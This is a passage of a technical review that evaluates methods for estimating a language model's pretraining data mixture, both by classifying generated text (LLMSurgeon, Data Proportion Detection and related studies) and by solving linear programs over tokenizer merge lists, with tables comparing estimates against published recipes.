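2. Train a classifier on known examples of every domain in the taxonomy, and run it on the generated texts.
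3. Correct the counts for the classifier's typical mistakes, using its confusion matrix.
4. Report the corrected shares as the training mixture.

Generating text from the model, classifying it by domain and correcting the resulting proportions gives an estimate of the mixture of domains in the generated text. Reporting this as the training mixture also assumes that the model generates each domain in the same proportion as it appeared in the training data.

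### Why samples should match the training data

Pretraining minimises the model's average loss, the negative log-probability it assigns to the training text. If p(x) is the probability of document x in the training data and q(x) is its probability under the model, the average loss per document is

H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far q is from p, and is zero only when the two are identical. A model that reached this minimum would give the documents of domain i a total probability of αᵢ, the domain's share of the documents. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so a fraction αᵢ of the samples would come from domain i.

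With other sampling settings, the mix of generated text no longer reflects the pretraining mixture. Suppose the first token determines whether a text will be web prose or code, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 favours the likelier tokens, which reduces the share of code to 12%. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can remove a small domain altogether.

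Real models don't reach the minimum loss, and a low loss is weak evidence that they have learned the right shares. If 10% of the training documents are code but the model begins 20% of its documents as code, the extra loss is 0.037 nats per document (a nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm). Over a 500-token document, that is 0.00007 nats per token, too little for a developer to notice in a total loss of perhaps 2 nats per token. The model may still learn the shares well, since it trains on an enormous number of document openings, but only experiments can show whether it does.

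Training mixtures are also measured in tokens, whereas the procedure usually counts texts, and most implementations cut each text off after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If half of a corpus's tokens are in books of 100,000 tokens and half are in web pages of 1,000, only one document in 101 is a book. A perfect model that always started a new document would therefore start a book in about 1% of its samples. A prompt that doesn't signal the start of a document may bring the result closer to 50%, because developers usually cut training text into fixed-length windows, and a window can begin in the middle of a book. Outsiders rarely know how a developer prepared the windows.

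*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect support for sampling without a prompt. The study searched the whole public pretraining corpus of the small SmolLM models for the passages closest in meaning to each generated text. Text that the models generated without a prompt was closer to the corpus than their continuations of human-written documents. Similarity mostly fell as the generated passages got longer. However, the study did not measure proportions, and a model could imitate its training documents closely while producing them in the wrong proportions.

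### Tracing generated text to its dataset

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether a model's generated text still resembles the dataset it was trained on. They used three datasets, RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, all filtered from Common Crawl. A classifier with 160 million parameters identified the source of unseen original texts 89.76% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then generated 8,192 texts from each of three base models, one trained on each dataset. The same classifier identified the source dataset of these texts 89.15% of the time.

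A loss of 0.6 points is encouraging for label shift, the assumption that text within a domain stays the same, but the assumption is not literally true. Mansour and Heckel trained other classifiers to tell each original dataset from its model's imitation, and these classifiers were right about 90% of the time. The models' text is therefore recognisably different from the original, but mostly in ways that don't make it look like another dataset. Even if overall accuracy were unchanged, individual error rates could have changed in ways that cancel out, and the confusion-matrix correction depends on those rates.

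Each of these three models had a single source, so there were no proportions to estimate. To test whether the method could estimate them, Mansour and Heckel used two SlimPajama models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 330 billion tokens in known proportions. One had trained on books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and the other on those four plus C4, arXiv and StackExchange. They generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting each text from one random token, and counted the classifier's labels. For most sources, the share of labels was close to the true share of the training data. The main error was that the classifier labelled some Common Crawl text as C4.

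They also ran the seven-source classifier on the four-source model to see whether it would report data that the model had never trained on. It assigned almost no text to arXiv or StackExchange, but it again assigned some to C4. An estimate near zero was therefore informative for distinctive domains, but an estimate above zero for C4 did not prove that the model had trained on C4.

The test covered only two models from one research project, but the result supports the idea that a base model roughly reproduces the proportions of its training data.

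### Data Proportion Detection

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, tried to avoid assuming that the generation and training mixtures are equal. They wanted to calculate one from the other, using two formulas. One relates domain i's share of the generated text, γᵢ, to the model's average loss on that domain:

γᵢ = exp(−E[loss]).

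The other is a data mixing law, an empirical formula for how the loss on a domain depends on the training mixture:

E[loss] ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁α₁ + … + tᵢₙαₙ).

Here c, k and t are constants that researchers fit to trained models. Substituting one formula into the other and taking logarithms twice gives linear equations whose solution is α = T⁻¹β, where T is the matrix of the t's and βᵢ = log[−(log γᵢ + cᵢ)/kᵢ].

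The formula for γᵢ is wrong. A domain's share of the output is the total probability of all its texts, but Liang and colleagues start from the average probability of a text in the domain. If a model produces two domains equally often, one with 1,000 equally likely texts and the other with 10, the average probability of a text is 0.05% in the larger domain and 5% in the smaller one. The formula gives these averages as the domains' shares, when both shares are really 50%.

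A further step replaces the average of exp(−loss) with exp(−average loss). By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second, and they are equal only if every text has the same loss. For two equally common texts with losses of 1 and 3, the average of exp(−loss) is 0.21, while exp(−average loss) is 0.14.

For a perfectly fitted model whose domains don't overlap, the right-hand side of the formula equals αᵢ exp(−Hᵢ), where Hᵢ is the entropy of the text within the domain. The formula therefore confounds how common a domain is with how varied its text is, and the variety dominates. A 500-token text with a loss of 2 nats per token has a total loss of 1,000, which would give its domain a share of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Using the loss per token instead gives reasonable-looking numbers, but they measure predictability, so any domain with a loss of 1 nat per token would get a share of 37%,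 however little of it the model produced.

Even with a correct formula, the inversion would need n² + 2n constants, or 63 for seven domains, and fitting them would require training many models on different mixtures. Liang and colleagues didn't have these constants for MAP-Neo 7B, the open base model they used for their test, so they skipped the inversion and used the generated shares directly. Their experiment therefore tests the ordinary sampling procedure but does not test the derivation.

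Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 texts at temperature 1 and classified them with a version of Llama 3 that they had finetuned on 10,000 documents from each category. The estimates were accurate for Common Crawl and code, which make up much of the training data, and inaccurate for the other categories. Sampling noise can't explain the inaccuracy, since with 100,000 independent texts no share has a standard error above 0.16 percentage points. They attribute it to messy output, such as fragments of web-page markup, and to the classifier, whose accuracy was just above 90%. They also didn't correct for texts that the classifier put in the wrong category. If 60% of a model's output is web text and the classifier mistakes 2% of that for a domain with a true share of 1%, the domain's estimated share more than doubles.

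Chen and colleagues survey this method and the tokenizer-based one, and judge that such inverse methods are still significantly limited in accuracy and practical usability.

### LLMSurgeon and its benchmark

LLMSurgeon, the method of Luo and colleagues, adds the correction for the classifier's mistakes. They finetune DistilBERT, a small language model, as the classifier, using 5,000 documents from each domain. They then run it on held-out documents from each domain and record the average probability it assigns to every domain. These averages form a "soft" confusion matrix, which retains more information than a table of final labels. LLMSurgeon uses this matrix to correct the classifier's average probabilities on the generated texts.

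Their benchmark, LLMScan, consists of eight open models with published recipes. It uses three taxonomies: six broad sources, 17 parts of a public dataset called the Pile, and 87 programming languages. The last column below is the score for giving every domain an equal share, calculated from the published mixtures:

| Model | Domains | LLMSurgeon | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 6 | 95.1% | 34.7% |
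| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 35.6% |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 6 | 94.3% | 34.7% |
| Amber-13B | 6 | 78.9% | 41.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 66.0% | 52.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | 61.9% | 52.3% |
| StarCoder-15.5B | 87 | 30.4% | about 25% |

Small differences between these scores probably mean little. The example in Luo and colleagues' code repository generates text from 300 prompts, with up to 512 new tokens each. With 300 independent texts, sampling noise alone would lower the average score to about 97%, even if the classifier were perfect and the model exactly reproduced LLaMA-1's mixture.

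The errors for individual domains are more revealing than the totals. Here are the true and estimated shares for three models, including OLMo-3, which Luo and colleagues tested separately:

| Domain | LLaMA-1 7B | Amber-13B | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.6% → 81.6% | 68.5% → 49.7% | 76.9% → 75.4% |
| GitHub | 4.5% → 8.3% | 23.3% → 41.6% | 7.1% → 12.4% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% → 5.6% | 1.7% → 4.5% | 0.04% → 8.3% |
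| Books | 4.5% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 12.6% → 3.4% |
| arXiv | 2.5% → 0.07% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 0.8% → 0.09% |
| StackExchange | 2.5% → 0.06% | 1.7% → 0.5% | 2.6% → 0.4% |

The estimate for LLaMA-1 7B is almost perfect for web text, but it includes practically no scientific papers and no StackExchange, while Meta's own table lists about 2% of each. (Luo and colleagues use 2.5% for StackExchange, though Meta's figure is 2.0%.) For OLMo-3, the estimate overstates Wikipedia about two-hundredfold. It also gives a low figure for books. The code repository includes a downloader for PDF documents, so the "books" in that mixture may be largely PDFs, which a classifier trained on ordinary books is unlikely to recognise.

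The finer taxonomies produce larger errors. For Pythia-12B, LLMSurgeon estimates the share of PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, at 4.7%, when the true share is 16.7%. It estimates NIH ExPorter, a collection of grant descriptions, at 7.5%, when the true share is 0.35%. Part of the error comes from confusing these two kinds of medical writing. But merging the Pile's three biomedical sources would remove only some of it, because their combined estimate is 13.2% and their true share is 20.6%.

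Luo and colleagues estimated the shares of Java and JavaScript in StarCoder's training data at zero, when the true shares are 13.0% and 9.7%. They estimated Python's share at 27.0%, about three times the true 9.1%. StarCoder's developers trained the model further on Python after the main run, which may explain some of the excess. If so, the published mixture for the main run was not quite the right reference for judging the estimates.

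### The effect of the prompt

A prompt can change the generation mixture as much as the training data does. Luo and colleagues compared six styles of prompt and measured the overlap accuracy of each:

| Prompt style | OLMo-1B | LLaMA-1 7B | Amber-13B | LLaMA-1 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94.5% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 94.3% |
| Conversational | 85.2% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Instructional | 80.5% | 89.4% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
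| Mathematical | 79.5% | 79.6% | 67.2% | 79.0% |
| Expository | 22.7% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Coding | 22.7% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 55.1% |

Coding prompts predictably produce too much code. The expository prompts are more worrying because they worked well on three models but failed on OLMo-1B. Their score of 22.7% on that model means the estimated share of web text was at most 22.7%, when the true share was 81.1%. An auditor who had previously used these prompts on LLaMA-1 could not have predicted the failure from their wording.

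Luo and colleagues adopted neutral prompts because they had the best average score over these four models, 90.7%. On Amber, though, conversational prompts would have scored 13.5 points higher. An auditor can't tell which style works best on an unfamiliar model without knowing its true mixture. A sensible precaution is to run several styles and treat the spread of the answers as part of the uncertainty. For Amber, that spread would be far larger than the sampling error.

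### Similar domains and the classifier

LLMSurgeon's good results on the six-domain taxonomy depend on combining C4 and Common Crawl into one web domain. When Luo and colleagues separated them, the score fell from 95.14% to 42.42% for LLaMA-1 7B and from 94.46% to 19.52% for OLMo-1B. For LLaMA-1, giving the seven domains equal shares scores higher, at 46.6%, and splitting the combined web estimate evenly between C4 and Common Crawl would score about 69%. The correction amplified small errors in the classifier's output, as the theory predicts for a poorly conditioned matrix.

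Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to the nearly identical distributions of text in the two sources. Mansour and Heckel's results suggest that the limitations of Luo and colleagues' classifier also contributed. Mansour and Heckel's classifier identified the source of human-written texts with 98.25% accuracy, choosing among six sources that included both C4 and Common Crawl. Even if all its mistakes were on texts from those two sources, it would have classified about 95% of those texts correctly. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each source, whereas 5,000 documents of ordinary length contain only a few million. A better classifier might therefore separate the two sources more reliably, although even Mansour and Heckel's assigned some generated Common Crawl text to C4.

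The choice of classifier made more difference than the correction did. On Amber, replacing DistilBERT with a simple method based on word frequencies lowered the score from 78.9% to 59.6%. The correction raised the scores by these amounts:

| Model | Classifier's raw average | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 92.77% | 94.46% |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 93.42% | 95.14% |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 93.38% | 94.26% |
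| Amber-13B | 77.38% | 78.87% |
| StarCoder-15.5B | 26.47% | 30.37% |

The gains are all positive, but they are below two points on the six-domain models. That is about what one would expect when a classifier rarely confuses broad sources.

Tuning may also have raised the scores, because Luo and colleagues chose the classifier, the number of training documents and the prompt style after comparing scores on models whose mixtures they knew. For example, using 10,000 documents per domain instead of 5,000 raises Amber's score to 82.8% and lowers LLaMA-1 7B's to 92.4%. To address this, they fixed every choice using earlier OLMo models, then tested OLMo-3 without further changes. It scored 86.4%, compared with 94.5% for OLMo-1B and 89.2% for OLMo-2. The lower score could come from the lack of tuning or from a mixture that is harder to estimate, and one held-out model isn't enough to tell which.

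Luo and colleagues also applied the method to checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. The estimates for OLMo-1B were fairly steady, while those for Amber fluctuated widely before the error dropped near the end. Luo and colleagues suggest that Amber's developers may have introduced data in stages. The fluctuations could also reflect unstable output from a partly trained model, so they alone are not good evidence of staged data.

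### Finetuned models

The benchmark provides little evidence about the chatbots that most outsiders can access. Mansour and Heckel measured the effect of finetuning with a classifier that distinguishes RefinedWeb from DCLM-Baseline. It correctly classified 99.0% of original texts, 97.4% of texts from base models and 89.1% of texts from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Most text from the finetuned models could therefore still be traced to its pretraining dataset.

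Finetuning can also change how often a model chooses each subject. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports an experiment with eight prompts that left the topic open. Over 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1, the instruction-tuned model concentrated on far fewer topics than its base model in every subject area. Even a perfect classifier would measure this narrower distribution, and the investigator would mistake it for the training mixture.

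Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, show how different such distributions can be. They collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, using 36 brief prompts without a subject, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, because with it the models tended to ask what the user wanted. Even then, strong habits appeared:

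- OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics.
- Llama models most often produced literature, at 9.1%.
- DeepSeek models produced religious content 4.6% of the time, while GPT-OSS did so less than 0.05% of the time.
- Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's habit reflects extensive use of exam questions in training. That is plausible, but all the models had been trained further after pretraining, and the questions could have entered then. The GPT-OSS figures don't establish that half of its pretraining data was mathematics and code. Low figures are also easy to overinterpret. In Kwon and Zou's example, less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's output concerned law, yet the models don't necessarily do worse than others on legal tests.

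Sampling without the usual formatting can also make a model repeat the same phrase over and over. The share of texts that degenerated this way ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Kwon and Zou cut each text where the repetition began. Leaving it in would mean classifying some texts mainly by a repeated phrase that resembles nothing in the training data.

### Comparison with uninformed guesses

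On the two LLaMA-1 models, LLMSurgeon beats a guess based on OLMo-1B's recipe by four to five points. The reverse guess is more realistic. Meta published LLaMA-1's recipe before the developers of OLMo and Amber released their models, so an auditor could have used it as a guess for all of them. The scores for that guess below are not from Luo and colleagues. They come from applying the overlap formula to the published shares:

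| Model | LLMSurgeon | Guessing LLaMA-1's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| Amber-13B | 78.9% | 81.2% |

LLMSurgeon scores higher than the guess on two of the four models and lower on the other two, with an average of 87.2% against 86.7%. For these models, sampling and classifying the output gave an auditor almost nothing beyond what another company's published table already provided.

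An informed guess beats the 87-language estimate by even more. One such guess gives 10% each to C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript, and nothing to the other 77 languages. It scores at least 64% on StarCoder, more than twice LLMSurgeon's 30.4%. The list benefits somewhat from hindsight, but most programmers asked to name ten common languages would include many of the same ones.

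These comparisons show that a benchmark of broadly similar models can't distinguish a method that measures the mixture from one that always returns a typical mixture. They don't rule out that generated text contains information about the mixture. A guess based on LLaMA-1 would fail badly on a model with an unusual mixture, which is the kind of model an auditor would most want to detect.

Luo and colleagues' controlled experiment is more useful here because its mixtures are deliberately different. They trained three GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, on seven domains in different proportions. The balanced mixture had between 10% and 20% of everything, the book-heavy one was 70% books, and the web-heavy one was 75% Common Crawl and C4. The two guesses are again calculated from the published shares:

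| Mixture | LLMSurgeon | Equal shares | LLaMA-1's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75.6% | 82.9% | 53.0% |
| Book-heavy | 50.2% | 44.3% | 26.5% |
| Web-heavy | 87.5% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

LLMSurgeon scores 12 to 24 points higher than LLaMA-1's recipe on all three mixtures. It scores lower than equal shares on the balanced mixture, where equal shares are nearly correct, and only six points higher on the book-heavy one. Its average is 71.1%, compared with 60.2% for equal shares.

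The scores also show that the method's estimates responded to the data. The true book-heavy and web-heavy mixtures differ by 73 points, measured as half the sum of their absolute differences. By the same measure, the two estimates miss the true mixtures by 49.9 and 12.5 points, a total of 62.3 before rounding. If the estimates had been identical, their errors would have totalled at least 73 points, so they must differ by at least 10.7. That minimum is small for mixtures so far apart, and the book-heavy result shows that the method can still fail on a very unusual mixture. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap between books and other domains.

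### The toxic-data test

The clearest evidence that the estimates follow changes in the training data comes from an experiment in which Luo and colleagues varied a single ingredient. They trained GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the usual mixture with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that researchers use to test whether models produce offensive text. Then they added a toxic domain to the seven-domain taxonomy and estimated its share:

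| True toxic share | Estimated share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | +2.9 points |
| 10% | 12.0% | +2.0 points |
| 20% | 22.7% | +2.7 points |

The estimates rise with the true share of toxic data but are always two to three percentage points too high. Luo and colleagues describe this as 97% to 98% accuracy, which is 100% minus the error. By that measure, an estimate of 0% for the model trained on 5% toxic data would be 95% accurate.

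The published results don't include a model with no added toxic data. A straight line through the three estimates gives an estimate of about 2.5% when the true share is zero. If a clean model produced that estimate, an estimate of 3% for an unknown model would give an auditor no reason to suspect its developer of using toxic text. A clean model is the most important test case for an audit meant to detect contamination, and including one would have taken little extra work.

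The added text was also unusually easy to recognise. RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 short texts, and 5% of 12 billion tokens is 600 million, or 6,000 tokens per text, so each text must have appeared many times. Repetition makes text easier for a model to memorise, and the classifier could learn the form of these short fragments instead of their offensiveness. Toxic passages scattered through ordinary forum pages would be a harder test. Luo and colleagues propose the method only as a low-effort way to decide which models deserve closer examination. That use is reasonable if investigators first establish what results the method gives for clean models.

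### Replications and related methods

Luo and colleagues presented LLMSurgeon at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 and released their code, including a script for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. The script makes the method easy to run on a closed model, but there is no published training mixture to check the estimate against. No one appears to have independently replicated the work by early December.

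*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities instead of samples to choose domain weights, so that training on them moves one model closer to another. One of its targets is a small model trained on the Pile with four code-related sources at four times their normal weight, which raises their combined share from 18.9% to 75.6%. The method aims to imitate the target's behaviour, so the weights it chooses may differ from those the target's developer used. A target with such an unusual mixture would still be a good addition to LLMScan, because nobody could score well on it by guessing LLaMA-1's recipe.

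## Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

A tokenizer is much easier to analyse than the language model that uses it. Hayase (2026) points out in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* that outsiders know exactly which algorithm produced the tokenizer, that the algorithm is deterministic, and that anyone can rerun it on ordinary processors with little compute. None of this is true of a large language model. In controlled tests, Hayase and colleagues estimated tokenizer mixtures far more accurately than anyone has estimated training mixtures from generated text. However, a tokenizer's mixture may differ from the model's training mixture, and for LLaMA-1 it almost certainly does.

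### How merges record frequencies

Before byte-pair encoding starts merging pairs, it cuts the sample into words, usually at spaces, and no merge can cross a word boundary. Take a sample of 13 words, with "the" six times, "that" four times and "hat" three times:

| Merge | Winning pair | Count | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 10 | h + a and a + t, 7 each |
| 2 | a + t | 7 | th + e, 6 |
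| 3 | th + e | 6 | th + at, 4 |
| 4 | th + at | 4 | h + at, 3 |
| 5 | h + at | 3 | none |

The first merge reduces the count of h + a from 7 to 3, because the h in "that" is now part of "th". Comparing pairs at a given step therefore requires applying all the earlier merges.

A published tokenizer contains the order of the merges but not the counts. The order still carries information about the sample. If "that" had occurred six times and "the" four times, the first two merges would be the same, but "that" would enter the vocabulary before "the".

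### A bound from a single merge

Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English prose and Python code, and an investigator wants to know Python's share, α. The investigator counts pairs in separate samples of each. In this invented example, two pairs are far ahead of the rest:

| Pair | Per 1,000 bytes of English | Per 1,000 bytes of Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 24 | 4 |
| space + space | 1 | 60 |

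The tokenizer's first merge is space + space, so that pair must have been at least as common as t + h in the developer's sample:

1(1 − α) + 60α ≥ 24(1 − α) + 4α.

This simplifies to 79α ≥ 23, so Python made up at least 29% of the sample.

The next merge can supply an upper bound. Suppose it is t + h, and the closest competitor is a double space followed by another double space, which occurs 25 times per 1,000 bytes of Python and never in English. Then 24(1 − α) + 4α ≥ 25α, so α is at most 53%. The range is now 29% to 53%, and thousands of further merges can narrow it to almost a single value.

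An inequality limits the share only if the winning pair is more common than the losing pair in one domain and less common in the other, so not every merge helps. If t + h is more common than some rare pair in both English and Python, it will be more common in any mixture of them.

### The linear program

The same reasoning works for any number of domains. Let αᵢ be domain i's share of the tokenizer's sample, measured in bytes. Let cᵢ(p) be the frequency of pair p in the investigator's sample of domain i, after applying every merge before step t. If the tokenizer merged pair m at step t, then for every other pair p

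α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p).

All these inequalities are linear in the shares, so an investigator can find the shares with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that software can solve exactly.

In practice, the investigator and the developer have different samples, so the counts are noisy and there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues allow for this with slack variables, which are non-negative amounts added to the left side:

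vₜ + vₚ + α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p).

The program chooses the shares that minimize the sum of the slack variables. Each merge has a variable vₜ, which is large if the merged pair was unusually common in the developer's sample. Each competing pair has a variable vₚ, which is large if that pair is too common in the investigator's samples. For example, if the French sample contained the same cookie notice thousands of times, the notice's pairs would look too frequent at step after step. A single vₚ relaxes all the inequalities for one such pair, so the notice has less effect on the estimated share of French.

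The full program is too large to solve directly. The number of inequalities grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and even a version limited to the earlier merges can have tens of billions of them. Most never matter, so Hayase and colleagues add them only when needed:

1. Start with equal shares and set every slack variable to zero.
2. Find the inequalities that this solution violates.
3. Add them to a small program, along with their slack variables, and solve it.
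4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solution violates nothing.

The result is also the best solution to the full program. Leaving out inequalities cannot raise the minimum, so if the small program's solution satisfies the omitted ones, no solution to the full program can do better.

Step 2 is fast because each merge changes the counts of at most a few hundred pairs. The software stores only those changes and keeps the pairs in order of frequency, so it can stop searching as soon as it reaches a pair that satisfies its inequality. It can usually check 30,000 merges in under ten seconds. The whole calculation takes a few minutes for an easy case and up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

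### Accuracy on known mixtures

Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each setting, each on 10 GB of text in random proportions. They then estimated the proportions using up to 1 GB of text per domain from the same sources. Their measure of error is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a score lower by two means a typical error ten times smaller. The table also gives the equivalent typical error in percentage points. The scores for equal shares are not from Hayase and colleagues but follow from the way they drew the proportions:

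| Mixture | Random guess | Equal shares | Best simple method | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 languages | −1.39 (20 points) | −1.7 (14) | −2.12 (9) | −7.30 (0.02) |
| 5 programming languages | −1.39 (20 points) | −1.7 (14) | −2.54 (5) | −6.46 (0.06) |
| 5 English domains | −1.39 (20 points) | −1.7 (14) | −1.69 (14) | −3.74 (1.3) |
| 112 languages | −3.82 (1.2 points) | −4.1 (0.9) | −4.46 (0.6) | −7.69 (0.01) |

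They compared the program with two simple methods. One measures how efficiently the tokenizer compresses text from each domain. The other assigns each token in the vocabulary to the domain where it is most frequent, then counts the tokens in each domain. On the English domains (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), neither method was better than guessing equal shares.

The linear program is also least accurate on the English domains. Languages have very different common pairs, so many merges give useful bounds. Programming languages share brackets, indentation and English variable names. Books and web pages use largely the same words, with only slightly different frequencies. Even so, an error of 1.3 points is about a tenth of the error from guessing equal shares.

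### Samples from the wrong source, and missing languages

An investigator studying a real tokenizer doesn't have text from the developer's sources, cleaned by the developer's filters. To measure how much this matters, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles in the same languages. The score worsened from −7.66 to −3.53, meaning the typical error rose from 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. They describe the result as still 100 times better than random guessing, but their figures give a factor of about 50 in squared error, or seven in typical error. The typical error was about five times smaller than that of guessing equal shares.

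Larger samples always improved the estimates when they came from the right source, but with samples from the wrong source, accuracy improved at first and then got worse as the samples grew.

This is probably the most relevant test for commercial tokenizers, but it covers only languages, which are the easiest case. Hayase and colleagues did not publish a similar test for English domains, where the error was 1.3 points even with ideal samples.

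They also tested what happens when the investigator's list is incomplete. Starting from mixtures of 112 languages, they withheld between 1 and 50 languages from the program and measured the error on the rest. The error grew with the share of text in the missing languages, but stayed well below that of random guessing. A missing English source could increase the error more, because the merges from an unlisted collection of news articles would look much like those from web pages and books, whereas few Thai merges look like those of any other language on the list.

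Estimates are less accurate for tokenizers that use a version of byte-pair encoding starting from characters instead of bytes, as those of LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral did. In a test with ten languages and 3,000 merges, the score for such tokenizers was −4.09, a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with −7.65 for the byte version. Hayase and colleagues believe this is because writing systems differ in size. In a language with thousands of characters, each pair is rarer, so its merges come later in the list, and an estimate based only on the early merges is biased.

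### Commercial tokenizers up to 2024

The published estimates describe tokenizers released between 2019 and mid-2024, so they are a record of past practice:

| Tokenizer | Code | English web | English books | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 83.6% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 27.3% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude (first version) | 57.5% | 12.7% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 20.7% | 7.4% | 39.0% |
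| Mistral Nemo | 18.3% | 17.1% | 9.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma | 25.9% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 28.4% |

The rest is English Wikipedia and academic text. The broad changes fit what the companies announced. OpenAI trained the first GPT-3.5 model on both text and code, and presented GPT-4o as more multilingual than its predecessors. Nobody outside the companies can check the exact percentages, and Hayase notes that for many tokenizers these estimates are the only public information about the data.

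The small shares are less reliable than the large ones. Hayase and colleagues found 68 languages with at least 0.1% each in GPT-4o's tokenizer mixture. But their estimate for Lojban, an invented language with very few users, is 0.2%, the same as for Slovak. The web collection they used for counting contains 21 GB of Slovak and 1.5 MB of Lojban. OpenAI is unlikely to have had equal amounts of both, so an estimate of 0.2% for a language is probably mostly noise.

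Real merge lists also need cleaning before analysis. The first 1,395 merges in Gemma's list are runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces, apparently inserted by hand. Several other lists contain redundant merges created by a file conversion. Hayase and colleagues removed both kinds, because the inequalities hold only for merges that the algorithm chose by frequency.

A developer couldn't simply shuffle the merge list to hide the mixture. The tokenizer applies merges in order, so most changes to the order would split words in ways the model has never seen and make some tokens unreachable.

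### LLaMA's tokenizer and its published recipe

Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the data used to train LLaMA-1's tokenizer, compared with 4.5% in Meta's recipe for the model. They attribute the gap to the tokenizer and the model being trained on different data.

The figure for books is weak evidence for this on its own. The program separates English domains less well than languages, and it estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training data for every tokenizer studied. The estimate for GPT-2 was 15.4%, even though OpenAI built its dataset from web pages linked on Reddit and did not deliberately add books. OpenAI did find some books in the dataset, which could explain the estimate. The linked articles may also have resembled books more than they resembled the study's sample of general web text. If so, the estimate for LLaMA may be too high for the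 same reason.

The language shares are much stronger evidence. Subtracting code and the English domains leaves 31.7% of the tokenizer's sample for other languages, including 5.3% French and 5.1% German. The only deliberately multilingual source in the model's recipe is Wikipedia in 20 languages, which makes up 4.5% of the training mixture with English included. French and German alone have more than twice that share in the tokenizer estimate. The program distinguishes languages well, and even its weaker results on character-based tokenizers are off by about a point. An error of more than 25 points in the total is unlikely, so Meta probably did use different proportions for the tokenizer and the model, whatever the true share of books.

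Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, list the training data of LLaMA's tokenizer as the model's pretraining data. This is compatible with Hayase and colleagues' estimate if Meta drew the tokenizer's data from the same sources but took relatively more from Wikipedia and books. Hayase and colleagues found that English, code and the other languages of Meta's Wikipedia collection add up to 95.7% of their estimate, with 0.0% for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. The tokenizer therefore accurately showed which languages Meta used, but not how much weight each source had in training the model.

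The tokenizer estimate would have been a very poor guess at the model's training mixture. Its overlap accuracy against Meta's recipe is about 27%, or 59% if all text in other languages counts as web text. Guessing equal shares would score 34.7%, and guessing that everything is web text would score 82%.

### Extended and reused tokenizers

For Llama 3, Hayase and colleagues analysed only the merges that Meta added to the GPT-3.5 list. They applied the copied merges to their samples first, then wrote inequalities for the new ones. They estimated that the data behind the new merges was 48.5% non-English text and 30.2% code. Meta reported only that more than 5% of the model's own training data was non-English. A large difference is expected, because a developer extending an English-heavy tokenizer to more languages has good reason to use a sample full of those languages. The estimate assumes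 that Meta continued the ordinary algorithm on a single new sample; otherwise, the inequalities would not hold.

OpenAI also reused a tokenizer, extending GPT-4o's for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English. The extension adds tokens for formatting conversations, according to the model card, *gpt-oss*, and these tokens give no further information about the mixture. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the models' training data as mostly English text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Anyone who inferred the training data from the tokenizer would therefore expect far more non-English text than OpenAI describes.

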